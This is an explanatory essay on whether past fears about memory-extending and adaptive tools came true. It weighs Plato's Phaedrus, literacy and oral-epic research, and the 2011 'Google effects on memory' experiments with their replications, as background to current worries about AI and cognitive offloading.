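# Old fears about memory-extending and adaptive tools, and which proved correct

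## What are the fears, and how can they be tested?

Fears about memory-extending and adaptive tools are predictions that these tools will weaken their users' memory, skill or judgement. A memory-extending tool, such as a notebook, stores information or does mental work for its user. An adaptive tool records how a user behaves and changes what it offers in response, as a music app does when it queues songs like the ones its owner plays to the end. The fears go back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, in which Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful. Critics later made similar predictions about search engines, satellite navigation, teaching machines and personalised news, and much of the worry has moved to AI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

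Whenever critics raise fears about such a tool, others reply that critics feared every earlier tool and were wrong each time, so they are probably wrong now. The educator Gary Stager (2026) writes in *Thinking is Thinking* that every generation of adults believes the myth that children have become duller and lazier, and that a powerful new technology only increases their contempt. He dismisses the concept of cognitive offloading as "a foolish idea". The term means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, as a shopper does with a list. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, the technology writer Niall Kitson (2026) gives an example from the 1940s, when newspapers described the first electronic computers as a controlled monster that might soon take control.

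Their opponents answer that AI differs in kind from earlier tools. In his essay *The Medium is Learning Us* (2026), Craig Swann writes that calculators took over arithmetic and satellite navigation took over the making of mental maps, but each of these was a step in some larger activity that survived. He thinks AI takes over the activity itself, because writing an essay is a way of thinking, and a person who hands over the essay hands over the thought. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), by Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi, makes the claim more carefully. It argues that earlier tools stored or transmitted the products of reasoning, while AI agents are the first to offer a substitute for the step of inference. In *Cognitive offloading* (2026), the philosopher Martin Lenz raises a similar worry without claiming that AI is new in kind. He says people did well for a long time by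 sharing out the work of preparing food, until the sharing led to fast food and its diseases. Cognitive offloading may have a similar tipping point.

Both camps accept, without checking, that the earlier fears were wrong. Swann concedes that each earlier generation of worriers was "basically wrong". Kallel and El Louadi describe a long run of confident predictions of mental decline, "each subsequently falsified", and think this should lower the odds that the newest one is right.

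### Were the earlier alarms false?

The argument from past false alarms depends on someone having measured the old fears and refuted them. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) examined how such fears rise and end, and found little sign that this had happened. She describes a cycle with four stages. A society begins to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of its children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory from earlier technologies to build on, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Their answers come too slowly to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology.

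Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Hardly anyone worries about that now. Orben reviews the fears about radio, comic books, television, video games and social media, and reports that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases. People moved on to worrying about the next thing. Researchers disagreed about television. An early British study found no rise in children's aggression, while a later American task force named television violence as one cause of the violence in society.

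A popular cartoon version of Orben's paper leaves out this point. In Pessimist's Archive's *Types of Moral Panic Papers* (2021), a paper asking whether novels corrupt children leads to a "meta study" (a study that pools the results of many others) finding that they do not. The same pair follows for films, then for radio. Orben does mention reassuring research on television, but reports that it did little to ease the critics' worries.

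A complaint might also die out unanswered because people have grown used to the technology. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023), personal experience with a technology makes people less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young, and complaints focus on whatever is new. If so, a fear will fade once nobody remembers life without the tool, whether or not the tool did any harm. Unfamiliarity also gives people a motive to worry that has nothing to do with evidence. In *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (2026), José Picardo, who advises schools, argues that the reaction to AI in schools fits the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of a moral panic, a rapid rise of public concern about something that seems to threaten society's values. But a panic can form around a real danger, and Picardo admits that nobody yet knows the true size of the harm.

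The usual list of old fears is also a poor selection, and part of it is fiction. People still cite a complaint that pupils "depend on paper too much" and cannot clean a slate, supposedly made by a head teacher in 1815, as proof that adults always grumble. Kim LaCapria (2019), in *Students Today Depend on Paper Too Much*, traces it to Gene Zirkel, a humour columnist for a mathematics teachers' journal, who made it up in 1978 along with similar complaints about shop-bought ink, fountain pens and ballpoints.

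The genuine items have a different fault, which is that people remember them because they now sound silly. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that one can as easily list dangers that people feared too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To conclude that a new alarm is probably false, one would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone could count them. He was writing about predictions of AI catastrophe, but his argument applies here too. He adds that even the old fear of coffee, the favourite comic example, had some basis. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee-house organising did play a part in the English revolution of 1688 and the French one of 1789.

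Some people have tried to count how many warnings about health hazards proved correct. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged, with a generation's hindsight, that 18 were valid and 13 were not. According to Resources' review of his *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the amount of news coverage made no difference to the odds that a warning was valid. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that other writers had cited as needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Only four were false alarms by the chapter's definition. That definition is strict because it leaves out every scare on which no regulator acted, as a critic writing for the Cambridge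 Network complained. The two counts also overlap, since Hansen and Tickner drew many of their cases from Mazur. Neither count gives the odds for memory-extending or adaptive tools, which pose different risks from hazards such as pesticides. Still, together they make it hard to believe that alarms about technology are nearly always false.

Some fears came true, but people did not mind. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who thinks AI is one more labour-saving layer on top of the others, recalls in Hardcore Software's *From Typewriters to Transformers* that teachers opposed typewriters in class because pupils would forget how to write by hand. "They were right", he says. By college he could barely manage joined-up writing, which he does not miss. *The Slow Theft*, an essay on a 2026 paper by Van Damme and Fadel, makes the same point about a far larger change. Writing displaced whole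 traditions of recitation from memory, and societies lost something even though they adapted. People who argue from past false alarms count such cases as errors, but the critics had the facts right, and most people later decided that the benefits outweighed the loss.

The argument still supports the modest conclusion that people raise alarms readily, so an alarm alone is weak evidence of harm. The claim that a tool differs in kind from earlier ones deserves the same caution, because critics have made it before. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio worse than any earlier medium because no lock could keep it out of the home.

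### What a tool might weaken

A learned skill is a specific ability that a person builds by practice, such as mental arithmetic or finding one's way round a town. A basic ability is a general mental capacity on which many skills rest, such as working memory, which a person uses to hold a phone number in mind while looking for a pen. Van Damme and Fadel draw a similar line between foundational capacities, including attention and the forming of memories, and routine procedures such as calculation. Someone who loses a skill does worse at one kind of task and can usually regain it with practice, whereas a weaker working memory would be a handicap in nearly everything. Falling scores in mental arithmetic don't show that calculators have damaged working memory. Testing that claim requires a separate measure, such as asking people to repeat strings of digits backwards.

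Offloading also covers some very different habits. *The Slow Theft* takes from the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner a distinction between offloading in a narrow sense, where the person still thinks and the tool helps, and outsourcing, where the system thinks and the person consumes the result. A cook who sets a timer is offloading in this sense, while a student who submits a chatbot's essay is outsourcing. *The Slow Theft* also explains how one habit could lead to the other, using a model by Risko and Gilbert (2016) in which people offload whenever the outside store is more efficient than their own heads. Each decision is sensible on its own, but if the tool keeps improving, people can stop practising a skill without ever choosing to give it up.

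A loss of skill is easy to miss when people are tested only with the tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that two classes can each answer 14 of 20 sums in their heads. For a year, one class uses calculators and the other practises without them. At the end, the calculator class gets 19 right with calculators and 11 without, while the other class gets 15 right in its head. The calculator class's aided performance (how well it does with the tool) has gone up and its unaided performance (how well it does without the tool) has gone down, so either test alone would give an incomplete picture.

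Whether the calculator class is better off depends on how often its students have a calculator. If a calculator is available half the time, they average (19 + 11) ÷ 2 = 15, the same as the other class. If it is available more often, they score higher. Every phone now has a calculator, which favors the calculator class, but an average can hide poor results on the occasions that matter most. Swann gives the example of a self-driving car, which hands control back in unusual situations that the driver is out of practice at handling.

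Stager's story in praise of ChatGPT is about how well he did with its help. Over brunch he was struggling to explain an idea from a podcast, and ChatGPT corrected his confusion of two terms, which improved the conversation. He also says he could never pass a test on that podcast, and a test is what his opponents have in mind. Callum Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, reports an MIT study in which writers who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it.

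### How large is a difference?

The unaided gap between the invented classes was four sums. Whether that is a lot depends on how much pupils' scores vary anyway. The effect size d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of one pupil's score from the average. If the standard deviation is 5 sums, d is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If d is 0.8 and scores follow a bell curve, the average calculator pupil would stand about 21st from the bottom among a hundred pupils from the practising class. If the gap were one sum, d would be 0.2 and the same pupil would stand about 42nd, a difference a teacher would probably not notice without a test.

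The measure r describes how closely two quantities go together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no link) to 1. If a survey found an r of −0.3 between hours of calculator use and unaided scores, squaring it would give 0.09, meaning that calculator use goes with 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Real figures can be far smaller. According to the magazine Future, Orben's work on teenagers found that technology use went with less than half a per cent of the variation in well-being, about the same as eating potatoes. That is an r of no more than about 0.07 in size. The measure also doesn't show which way the influence runs, since pupils who are bad at sums may use a calculator more often.

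### Five questions and four verdicts

A fear about a tool becomes something one can check after answering five questions.

1. What exactly did the critics predict? "It will rot their minds" is untestable. "Pupils who use calculators for a year will do fewer sums in their heads" is a prediction.
2. For whom? A child who never builds a skill is in a different position from an adult who lets one rust. Orben complains that early research on each new technology lumps all its users together.
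3. Compared with what? The practising class, if someone gave it calculators at the end, might score 19 as well. In that case the year with calculators bought spare time and no extra marks.
4. Did the researchers measure people with the tool or without it?
5. Did the gains outweigh the loss, and for the same people who bore it?

Orben's checklist for researchers overlaps with this one. She asks them to name the particular use of the technology, the people, the time frame, and the size and direction of the effect. The time frame is worth borrowing, because a dip one minute after using a tool is a different finding from a dip one year later. She does not ask what happens when the tool goes away, because she was mostly concerned with children's well-being.

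The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Appeared as predicted | The loss turned up in the people, and in roughly the form, that the critics named |
| Appeared in part | A loss turned up, but it was smaller or narrower than the prediction, or confined to some users |
| Did not appear | Good studies looked for the loss and would have found one large enough to matter |
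| Never properly tested | Nobody looked, or the studies could not have settled the question |

A fear that came true still counts as true if nobody regrets the loss, so the fifth question does not change the verdict. A lack of reported harm is not enough for a verdict of "did not appear". On Orben's account, the alarm over radio addiction belongs under "never properly tested". The fear that typewriters would ruin handwriting also belongs there for now, if the only evidence is Sinofsky's memory of his own handwriting.

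## What did Socrates fear about writing, and was he right?

The most quoted of the old fears comes from Plato's *Phaedrus* (274c to 277a). People who cite it usually mention only the prediction that writing will make learners forgetful. Socrates also complains that readers will look wise without having been taught, and that a written text gives every reader the same words and cannot answer questions. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

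### The passage step by step

After discussing with his friend Phaedrus what makes a speech good, Socrates asks when it is proper to write and begins his answer with a story. The Egyptian god Theuth shows King Thamus his inventions, which include arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and letters, and Thamus asks what use each one has. Theuth promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories, calling them an "elixir of memory and wisdom" in Harold Fowler's translation, hosted by the online library Perseus. The Greek word translated as "elixir", *pharmakon*, can mean a remedy or a poison. In *The AI writing debate is eerily similar to the one that rocked ancient Greece*, Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026) recall the philosopher Jacques Derrida's argument that nobody can settle which of the two it means here.

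Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention because he is too fond of it. He predicts that people who learn letters "will not practice their memory" because they will trust marks outside themselves. He says Theuth has mistaken an elixir of reminding for one of memory. The harm he predicts comes from disuse, as in most later fears about memory-extending tools.

In the same speech, Thamus predicts that pupils will read many things "without instruction", so they will seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant, and they will be hard to get along with. This problem comes from the lack of a teacher, so even a reader with a perfect memory could suffer from it.

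Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, and Socrates replies that people used to listen even to an oak or a rock if it told the truth. He then criticises writing directly, comparing it to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when questioned, and written words "always say only one and the same thing". A scroll also reaches both people who understand it and people who have no business with it, and when someone abuses it, only its author can defend it.

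Socrates contrasts writing with live teaching, which plants words in a learner's mind. Such speech "knows to whom it should speak, and before whom to be silent". He compares the good teacher to a sensible farmer, who may force a few plants in a pot for a festival and enjoy seeing them sprout in eight days, but sows the seed he cares about in suitable soil and waits until the eighth month. The teacher likewise picks a suitable soul and plants words there that will bear seed in other minds. At 277c, Socrates makes this a rule for all speakers: they must study the different kinds of soul, then offer elaborate speeches to complex souls and simple talk to simple ones.

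A writer cannot meet that standard, because the words are fixed before the reader begins. So the third complaint is that writing does not adapt to its reader. Critics of adaptive tools have mostly worried about the opposite, that a tool fits its user too closely.

### Did Plato believe it?

King Thamus makes the claim about memory in a tale that Socrates tells in a dialogue by Plato. Yuzwa, in *Speaking of the Written Word*, calls the tale Plato's own invention and notes that Plato never appears as a speaker in any of his dialogues. Socrates does endorse the king's view, saying that only a simpleton would expect anything clear and certain from writing, or think it good for more than reminding someone who already knows the subject. But the real Socrates wrote nothing, while Plato wrote for most of his adult life, and scholars have argued about the mismatch ever since.

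The novelist Umberto Eco said in a 1996 talk that the passage was ironic, because Plato was arguing against writing in writing. *Plato, Umberto Eco and the Daimon of Writing*, published in VoegelinView, quotes Eco and disagrees with him. The Tübingen School, a group of German scholars, takes the criticism at face value and infers that Plato kept his deepest doctrines for conversation. Followers of the political philosopher Leo Strauss reply that a Platonic dialogue has some of the flexibility of conversation and so escapes the criticism. Tanja Staehler, who has compared the two schools, finds both readings one-sided.

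Some readers partly agree with Socrates. The introduction to Nehamas and Woodruff's translation of Plato's *Phaedrus* suggests that knowledge exists only in minds, as Socrates says, but that working through a dialogue may be a good way to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Plato considers it highly likely that he meant his books as aids to philosophical conversation. It also cites his *Laws*, whose main speaker wants each law to have a written preface explaining the reasons for it. Plato is unlikely to have proposed this if he thought nobody could learn from a text.

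Hatab (2007), in *Writing Knowledge in the Soul*, goes further and argues that Plato distrusted the spell of recited poetry more than he distrusted books. He notes that the *Laws* requires schools to teach reading and writing, and that Socrates describes the best kind of knowledge as words *written* in the soul. In Hatab's view, the skills Plato prized, such as defining a thing and dividing it into kinds, come from literacy. The media scholar Charles Ess (2026), in *new chapter on the Phaedrus*, a post to an academic mailing list, dates the habit of citing the passage as an early moral panic to about 2012. He calls it deeply mistaken because he thinks Plato was asking how to use speech and writing together, each for what it does well.

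Socrates does see a use for writing. He says a wise man will store up reminders for the forgetfulness of old age, and that the best writings remind people of what they know. That makes it hard to read Plato as an enemy of writing. Plato probably did believe that a text can't respond to its reader, since he has Socrates argue the point at length and chose to write in a form where someone is always asking questions. The prediction that writing would cause forgetfulness is harder to attribute to Plato, because it rests on the word of a king in a fable, and nobody in the dialogue offers evidence for it.

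Plato may also have meant something other than ordinary memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* connects the complaint to recollection, his theory that the soul already holds knowledge that a skilled questioner can draw out. If Thamus thought people would lose recollection in this sense, a word-list test would miss the loss. Later Roman writers, however, took the complaint to be about ordinary memory, as do nearly all the people who quote it today.

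### What Roman writers noticed

Three centuries after Plato, Julius Caesar described the Druids, the priests of Gaul, in the *Gallic War*. Their pupils learned a great number of verses by heart, and some stayed in training for twenty years. The Druids used Greek letters for almost all their other business, but they thought it wrong to write their teaching down. Caesar guessed that they wanted to keep it from the common people and to have pupils go on exercising their memories. He added that most people who rely on writing become less diligent about learning thoroughly.

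That sounds like an eyewitness report of the effect Thamus predicted, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Caesar was guessing at the Druids' motives and may have been borrowing from Plato. Krebs (2018), in *'Greetings, Cicero!'*, treats the remark as an allusion to the *Phaedrus*. If he is right, it is not independent evidence for Plato's claim. Krebs also cites Seneca, who wondered whether memory might be more reliable without external support. Because the Druids did not write their verses down, none survive, a drawback Caesar does not mention.

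Quintilian had long practical experience of training memories when he wrote the *Institutio Oratoria*, a textbook of public speaking from the end of the first century AD. He reports Plato's view that once people have written something down, they stop guarding it in their memory and lose it through carelessness. But Quintilian thinks that concentration matters most, and he has noticed that when people spend several days writing something out to learn it, the effort fixes it in their minds. He also advises speakers to learn a speech from the tablets on which they drafted it, because they can then picture the page as they talk.

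Quintilian and Caesar may both be right. Writing something down so that you can forget it is different from writing it down to learn it, and psychologists have since compared the two in experiments with saved information. At the start of Plato's dialogue, Phaedrus is using a text to learn. He has had the speechwriter Lysias repeat a speech several times and has studied the scroll all morning. Socrates catches him with it under his cloak as he leaves the city to practise reciting, and Phaedrus admits that he still doesn't know the speech word for word. Xenophon, Plato's contemporary, describes an Athenian named Niceratus whose father made him learn all of Homer. Niceratus could still recite both epics, nearly 28,000 lines, although Athens had had written copies for generations.

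### Did people without writing remember more?

If writing weakens memory, people who have never had it should remember better. For a long time, epic poetry seemed to be the best evidence that they do, since somebody evidently carried poems as long as the *Iliad* in his head. The American classicist Milman Parry wanted to know how such poems came about, and according to the Center for Hellenic Studies, he spent time between 1933 and 1935 recording singers in Yugoslavia who still performed their own epics. After Parry's early death, his assistant Albert Lord continued the work and published *The Singer of Tales* in 1960.

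Many of the singers worked in coffee houses. In *Singers*, a chapter of that book, Lord explains that during Ramadan the men of a Muslim town fasted all day and then sat up all night listening to epics, so a singer needed about thirty songs to last the month. Đemo Zogić, who kept a coffee house in Novi Pazar, said that he had learned one of his songs after hearing Sulejman Makić sing it once, and that he sang it as Makić did, "word for word, and line for line". Parry had recorded both men, and when Lord compared the recordings he found that they told the same story in different words.

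Lord took Zogić's phrase as an emphatic way of saying that it was the same song, not as a lie. The singers could not read, and their idea of a word differed from a dictionary's. Another singer, Mujo Kukuruzović, told Parry's interpreter that a whole line of verse was a single word.

They managed their long performances by building the song afresh each time. A line has ten syllables, with a break after the fourth. The phrase *vino pije* ("is drinking wine") fills the first four, and the singer can complete the line with any hero whose name and title fill six, such as *lički Mustajbeže* (Mustajbey of the Lika) or *Kraljeviću Marko* (Prince Marko). Parry called a phrase of this kind a formula. Lord's *Introduction* adds the theme, a stock incident or description that singers reuse and can lengthen or shorten. Lord argued, in a passage he quotes again in *Homer as an Oral-Traditional Poet*, that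 the singer's real art lies more in creating phrases than in remembering fixed ones. In one of Parry's trials, the singer Avdo Međedović listened to a 2,294-line song he had never heard, then sang his own version of 6,313 lines.

These feats were remarkable, but the recall was not exact. In *Lengthy Verbatim Recall* (1985), the British psychologist Ian Hunter looked for reliable cases of people in cultures without writing repeating fifty or more words exactly, and found none. He argued that such recall requires a text, which gives the learner something fixed to rehearse and lets somebody else check the result. Zogić had no text, so he could not compare his song with Makić's and never found out that they differed. On Hunter's account, Thamus had it backwards, at least for exact memory, because writing made such memory possible.

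Lord found that younger Yugoslav singers who learned from printed songbooks came to think of one version of a song as the correct one and memorised it. They lost the ability to compose a song as they sang. Texts did lead to the loss of a skill, but the skill was composition, and the singers who lost it memorised more than their teachers had.

Hunter's claim has some exceptions. Ruth Finnegan, a scholar of African oral literature, pointed out that Somali poets often composed a poem in private before performing it, and that reciters then memorized it and tried to keep to the wording. In an essay on the Center for Hellenic Studies site, Lord accepts that such poetry exists but says it is mostly short songs that don't tell a story, not long epics.

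That answer does not work for the Vedas, the oldest scriptures of Hinduism. The *Rigveda* alone contains more than a thousand hymns, which most scholars date to before 1000 BC, and Brahmin families have passed it down by recitation with very little variation. Language Log's *Literacy* (2025) quotes the Indologist Frits Staal on how firmly these families kept writing out of the tradition. The oldest dated inscriptions in India are royal edicts of the third century BC. Manuscripts came much later, and scribes hardly ever copied the Vedas. One rule forbids a pupil to recite after eating flesh, seeing blood or a dead body, or writing.

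The reciters protect the wording by having pupils learn each verse in its normal order and then in several scrambled orders. If the words are a, b, c and d, one drill runs ab, bc, cd, and a harder one runs ab, ba, ab, then bc, cb, bc, and so on to the end. If someone drops or swaps words in the plain version, it no longer matches the scrambled ones. The drills therefore serve the purpose that Hunter assigned to a written text.

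The anthropologist Jack Goody suspected that all this depended on writing. He thought that cutting a hymn into separate words and rearranging them looked like the work of people who had seen words on a page. Staal disagreed in *The Independence of Rationality from Literacy* (1989), and the dates support him. Nobody can rule out Goody's idea, though, because the earliest reciters left no record except the hymns. If Staal is right, Hunter's rule fails, but that does little to support Thamus. The Vedic reciters show how much a few specialists can memorise after years of drill from childhood, and nobody would expect the same of an ordinary person who merely lacked an alphabet.

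### Readers and non-readers compared

Thamus was talking about everyone who learns to write, so the more useful comparison is between ordinary people who can read and those who can't. Early reports were mostly anecdotes. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett told of a Swazi herdsman who could list the cattle his employer had bought a year earlier, with their prices. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971), who worked in Liberia, reviewed such reports and found no evidence in them that non-literate people have better memories in general. One anthropologist had shown that people best remember themes their culture cares about, and another that reciting things in strict order is not typical of non-literate peoples. Bartlett's herdsman might have been interested in cattle or used to keeping track of them, or he might have had more words than most people for describing them.

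When Cole's team asked non-literate Kpelle villagers to recall lists of familiar objects, the villagers did not do especially well, and repeating the list helped them less than it helped pupils with several years of schooling. They did better when the experimenters linked each kind of object with a particular chair. Cole and Scribner (1974) suggest that people in traditional societies may rely a good deal on memory aids such as the rhythm and repetition of verse. If so, they have been using memory-extending tools all along, and writing replaced one kind with another.

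Pupils learn to read and go to school at the same time, so comparing them with villagers doesn't show which of the two causes a difference. Researchers could separate the two among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai invented a script in the nineteenth century, with a sign for each syllable, and men have taught it to one another at home ever since, mostly for writing letters and keeping accounts. Other Vai learn Arabic by memorising the Qur'an, others learn English in government schools, and some never learn to read. In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole describe this as a unique chance to study literacy apart from the classroom. *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), a review of their 1981 book, dates their time in Liberia to 1973–1978.

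They gave people three memory tasks: repeating a list of words in any order, retelling a story, and recalling in order a list that began very short and gained a word each round. The third task is close to how pupils learn the Qur'an, adding one piece at a time. People who had studied the Qur'an did better on it than non-readers and readers of Vai script, but they had no such advantage on the other two tasks. Readers of Vai script remembered about as well as people who could not read.

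So the loss Thamus predicted did not show up, and neither did the mental gains that many scholars had credited to literacy. In another 1978 article, Scribner and Cole criticize "the frailty of the evidence" that particular mental skills depend on writing. People's skills seem to have depended on what they practised. This is good evidence against a large, general effect of literacy, but it is a weak test of Thamus's prediction. The Vai had no libraries, and someone who writes a few letters a month does not rely much on paper to remember things. Scribner and Cole were also testing the theory that writing improves the mind, so they did not design their tasks to detect a loss.

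Other researchers have gone to Portugal, where many older people never learned to read. In some poor families the eldest daughter stayed at home to help while her younger sisters went to school. Comparing these sisters is fairer than most comparisons of readers and non-readers because they grew up in the same house. Alexandre Castro-Caldas and colleagues found in *The Illiterate Brain* (1998) that women who could not read repeated ordinary words about as well as women who could, but did worse with invented ones. Silva and colleagues (2012) tested working memory in illiterate adults and readers of the same age. The readers remembered longer strings of spoken items, but the two groups differed little, if at all, on the non-verbal tests.

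Learning an alphabet probably explains the gap, because it teaches people to hear a word as separate sounds, which helps them remember an unfamiliar string. So literacy seems to have strengthened basic memory for spoken material. Schooling may account for some of the gain, since almost all of these readers learned to read in school. The tests also measure memory over only a few seconds, whereas Thamus worried about what people would remember for years.

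Nobody measured memory in Greece before and after writing arrived. The Greeks had been using their alphabet for about four centuries when Plato wrote, and scientists only began measuring memory in the 1880s, with the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Comparing people who can and can't read today doesn't fill the gap, because someone who can't read still lives among calendars, receipts and literate relatives, and may never have practised the long recitations that a Greek without letters would have heard and learned. A proper test would follow a community as it took up writing and check what its members could recall at length, with and without their notes, but there are probably few places left where anyone could run one.

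The best argument for Thamus is that people train their memories when others need them to. Where writing took over the work of bards and priests, fewer people put in the years of practice, while the skill survived where it was still in demand, as among the Brahmins. But this loss was among specialists, and the surviving evidence shows no general decline among ordinary learners, the people Thamus had in mind.

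### Did readers only seem wise?

The Vai research is also somewhat relevant to the charge that people who read without a teacher will only appear to know things. People who had attended an English-language school did noticeably better on reasoning puzzles, especially when researchers asked them to explain their answers, but men who had learned the Vai script at home did not. Thamus was therefore right to separate reading from instruction, since a person can learn to read and write without gaining any of the mental habits that teachers pass on.

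He also predicted that such readers would think themselves wiser than they were, which researchers did not test among the Vai. A test would give the same material to one group as a text and to another through a teacher's questions. Each group would estimate how much it had understood, then take an exam. Psychologists have run similar tests on people who look things up online, but much too late to compare readers with people in a world without books.

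The case of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan offers evidence both for and against Socrates' fear. Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed thousands of theorems with hardly any proofs. He went on to make major discoveries, so nobody could call him ignorant. But he also sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy some false claims about prime numbers, and he did not know which of his results were wrong until he had someone to argue with.

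### Does it matter that a text cannot adapt?

Socrates's complaint that a text cannot answer questions needs no experiment to confirm it, since a scroll gave every reader the same words and a printed book still does. Writers try to get around this by anticipating objections and answering them, and by printing simpler editions for children. Scholars add notes for readers who come centuries later. Plato wrote dialogues, which include a person asking questions. None of these methods helps a reader whose question the author did not foresee.

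Socrates also predicted that texts would reach the wrong readers, with no author there to defend them, and this has happened to his own words. If Ess is right, many people now misuse the speech of Thamus as evidence that older people have always panicked about new things.

But Socrates overlooked that a text's fixed wording lets two people in different towns compare their copies and find where they differ. Zogić and Makić could not compare their songs this way, and went on believing that they sang the same words. People who replace fixed texts with a tool that answers each person differently also lose that check.

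On the scale set out earlier, two of Socrates' claims were never properly tested: that writing causes forgetfulness, and that it makes untaught readers seem wise when they are not. The other problem he described, that a text cannot adapt to its reader, appeared as predicted.

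## Does storing information outside the head make people forget it?

King Thamus predicted that people who relied on writing would stop exercising their memories. Nobody measured whether this happened to the Greeks, but a modern version is easy to test. An experimenter gives two groups the same facts, tells one group that a computer will keep them, and later asks both groups what they remember without the computer. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner ran the best-known experiments of this kind and published them in *Science* in 2011 as *Google Effects on Memory*.

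Wegner, a Harvard psychologist, had argued since the 1980s that couples and teams divide the work of remembering, an arrangement he called transactive memory. One partner keeps track of birthdays and the other knows when the car needs a service, so each only has to remember whom to ask. Sparrow and her colleagues suspected that people had begun to treat the computer as this kind of partner. Kang and Malvaso (2024) point out in *Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* that the internet is an unusual partner because it never relies on its users to remember anything in return.

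### The four experiments of 2011

In the first experiment, 46 students answered a block of easy trivia questions and a block of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each block, they saw words in blue or red and pressed a key for the colour while holding a six-digit number in mind. In this variant of the Stroop test, people respond more slowly when a word's meaning is already on their minds. After the hard questions, the students were slower to respond to words such as "Google" and "browser" than to words such as "hammer" and "piano". Sparrow's team concluded that people who don't know an answer start thinking about computers.

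In the second experiment, 60 students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain." The researchers told half of them that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would erase them. They also asked some students in each half to try to remember the statements, which made no clear difference. When the students wrote down everything they could recall, those who expected the computer to erase the statements remembered more.

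In the third experiment, 28 students typed 30 statements. After each one, they saw a message that the computer had saved it, saved it in a particular folder, or erased it. They then read a list of the statements, some slightly changed, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read before. They were right about 93 per cent of the erased statements, 88 per cent of the saved ones and 85 per cent of those saved in a folder.

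The fourth experiment had 34 students, and each statement went into one of six folders with generic names such as "Facts" or "Items". The students recalled 23 per cent of the statements but named the right folder for 49 per cent. Sparrow's team took this as transactive memory, with people remembering where a fact was rather than the fact itself. The comparison was uneven, though, because the folder questions mentioned each statement's topic and guessing among six folders would be right 17 per cent of the time, whereas the students had to recall the statements without any hint.

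The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted soon afterwards that the experiments had not involved the internet. People might forget just as much after writing facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend.

### Which results held up?

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They repeated the first of Sparrow's four experiments with 234 people and found no significant slowing on computer words. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word too often and had asked people to remember one number through a whole block, whereas the original students had a new number for every word. She also thought the computer words were out of date, since her team had collected its data in 2006, when Altavista and Netscape were familiar names. Camerer's group had asked the original researchers for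 their materials and received none.

Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, met most of these objections. He used new German words, checked beforehand that people associated them with the internet, showed each word once and gave a new number every time. After hard questions, his 89 participants took 821 milliseconds over the internet words and 825 over the others. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. His test was also flawed, because he departed from his published plan by leaving out everyone over 44. The original study's sample size is unclear, since its supplement gives 46 people but the statistic Sparrow's team reported implies at least 67.

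These failures count against the claim that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers. They do not affect the other three experiments, which are about forgetting. Later researchers have found the same kind of forgetting many times, provided that people trust the information to remain available. When participants have reason to think a file may vanish, they keep trying to remember its contents.

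Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants aged 12 to 89. They call the overall effect moderate, which by their standard means a d of about 0.5, and report separate figures for five kinds of outcome. The range beside each figure is its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data. If the range includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect.

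| What the studies measured | d | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (strain on working memory) | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Patterns of behaviour | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Confidence in one's own memory and intelligence | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Other cognitive measures | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Brain and body measurements | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

It is hard to learn much about forgetting from these numbers, because hardly any row measures it directly. Gong and Yang's examples of the first kind include Sparrow's paper and a trial of phone-based memory training for older people. Individual results range from −0.85 to 4.38, and a d above 4 would mean the two groups' scores hardly overlapped. Gong and Yang used only published work in English, which tends to favour positive results, and they checked for that bias by looking at how symmetrical a plot was.

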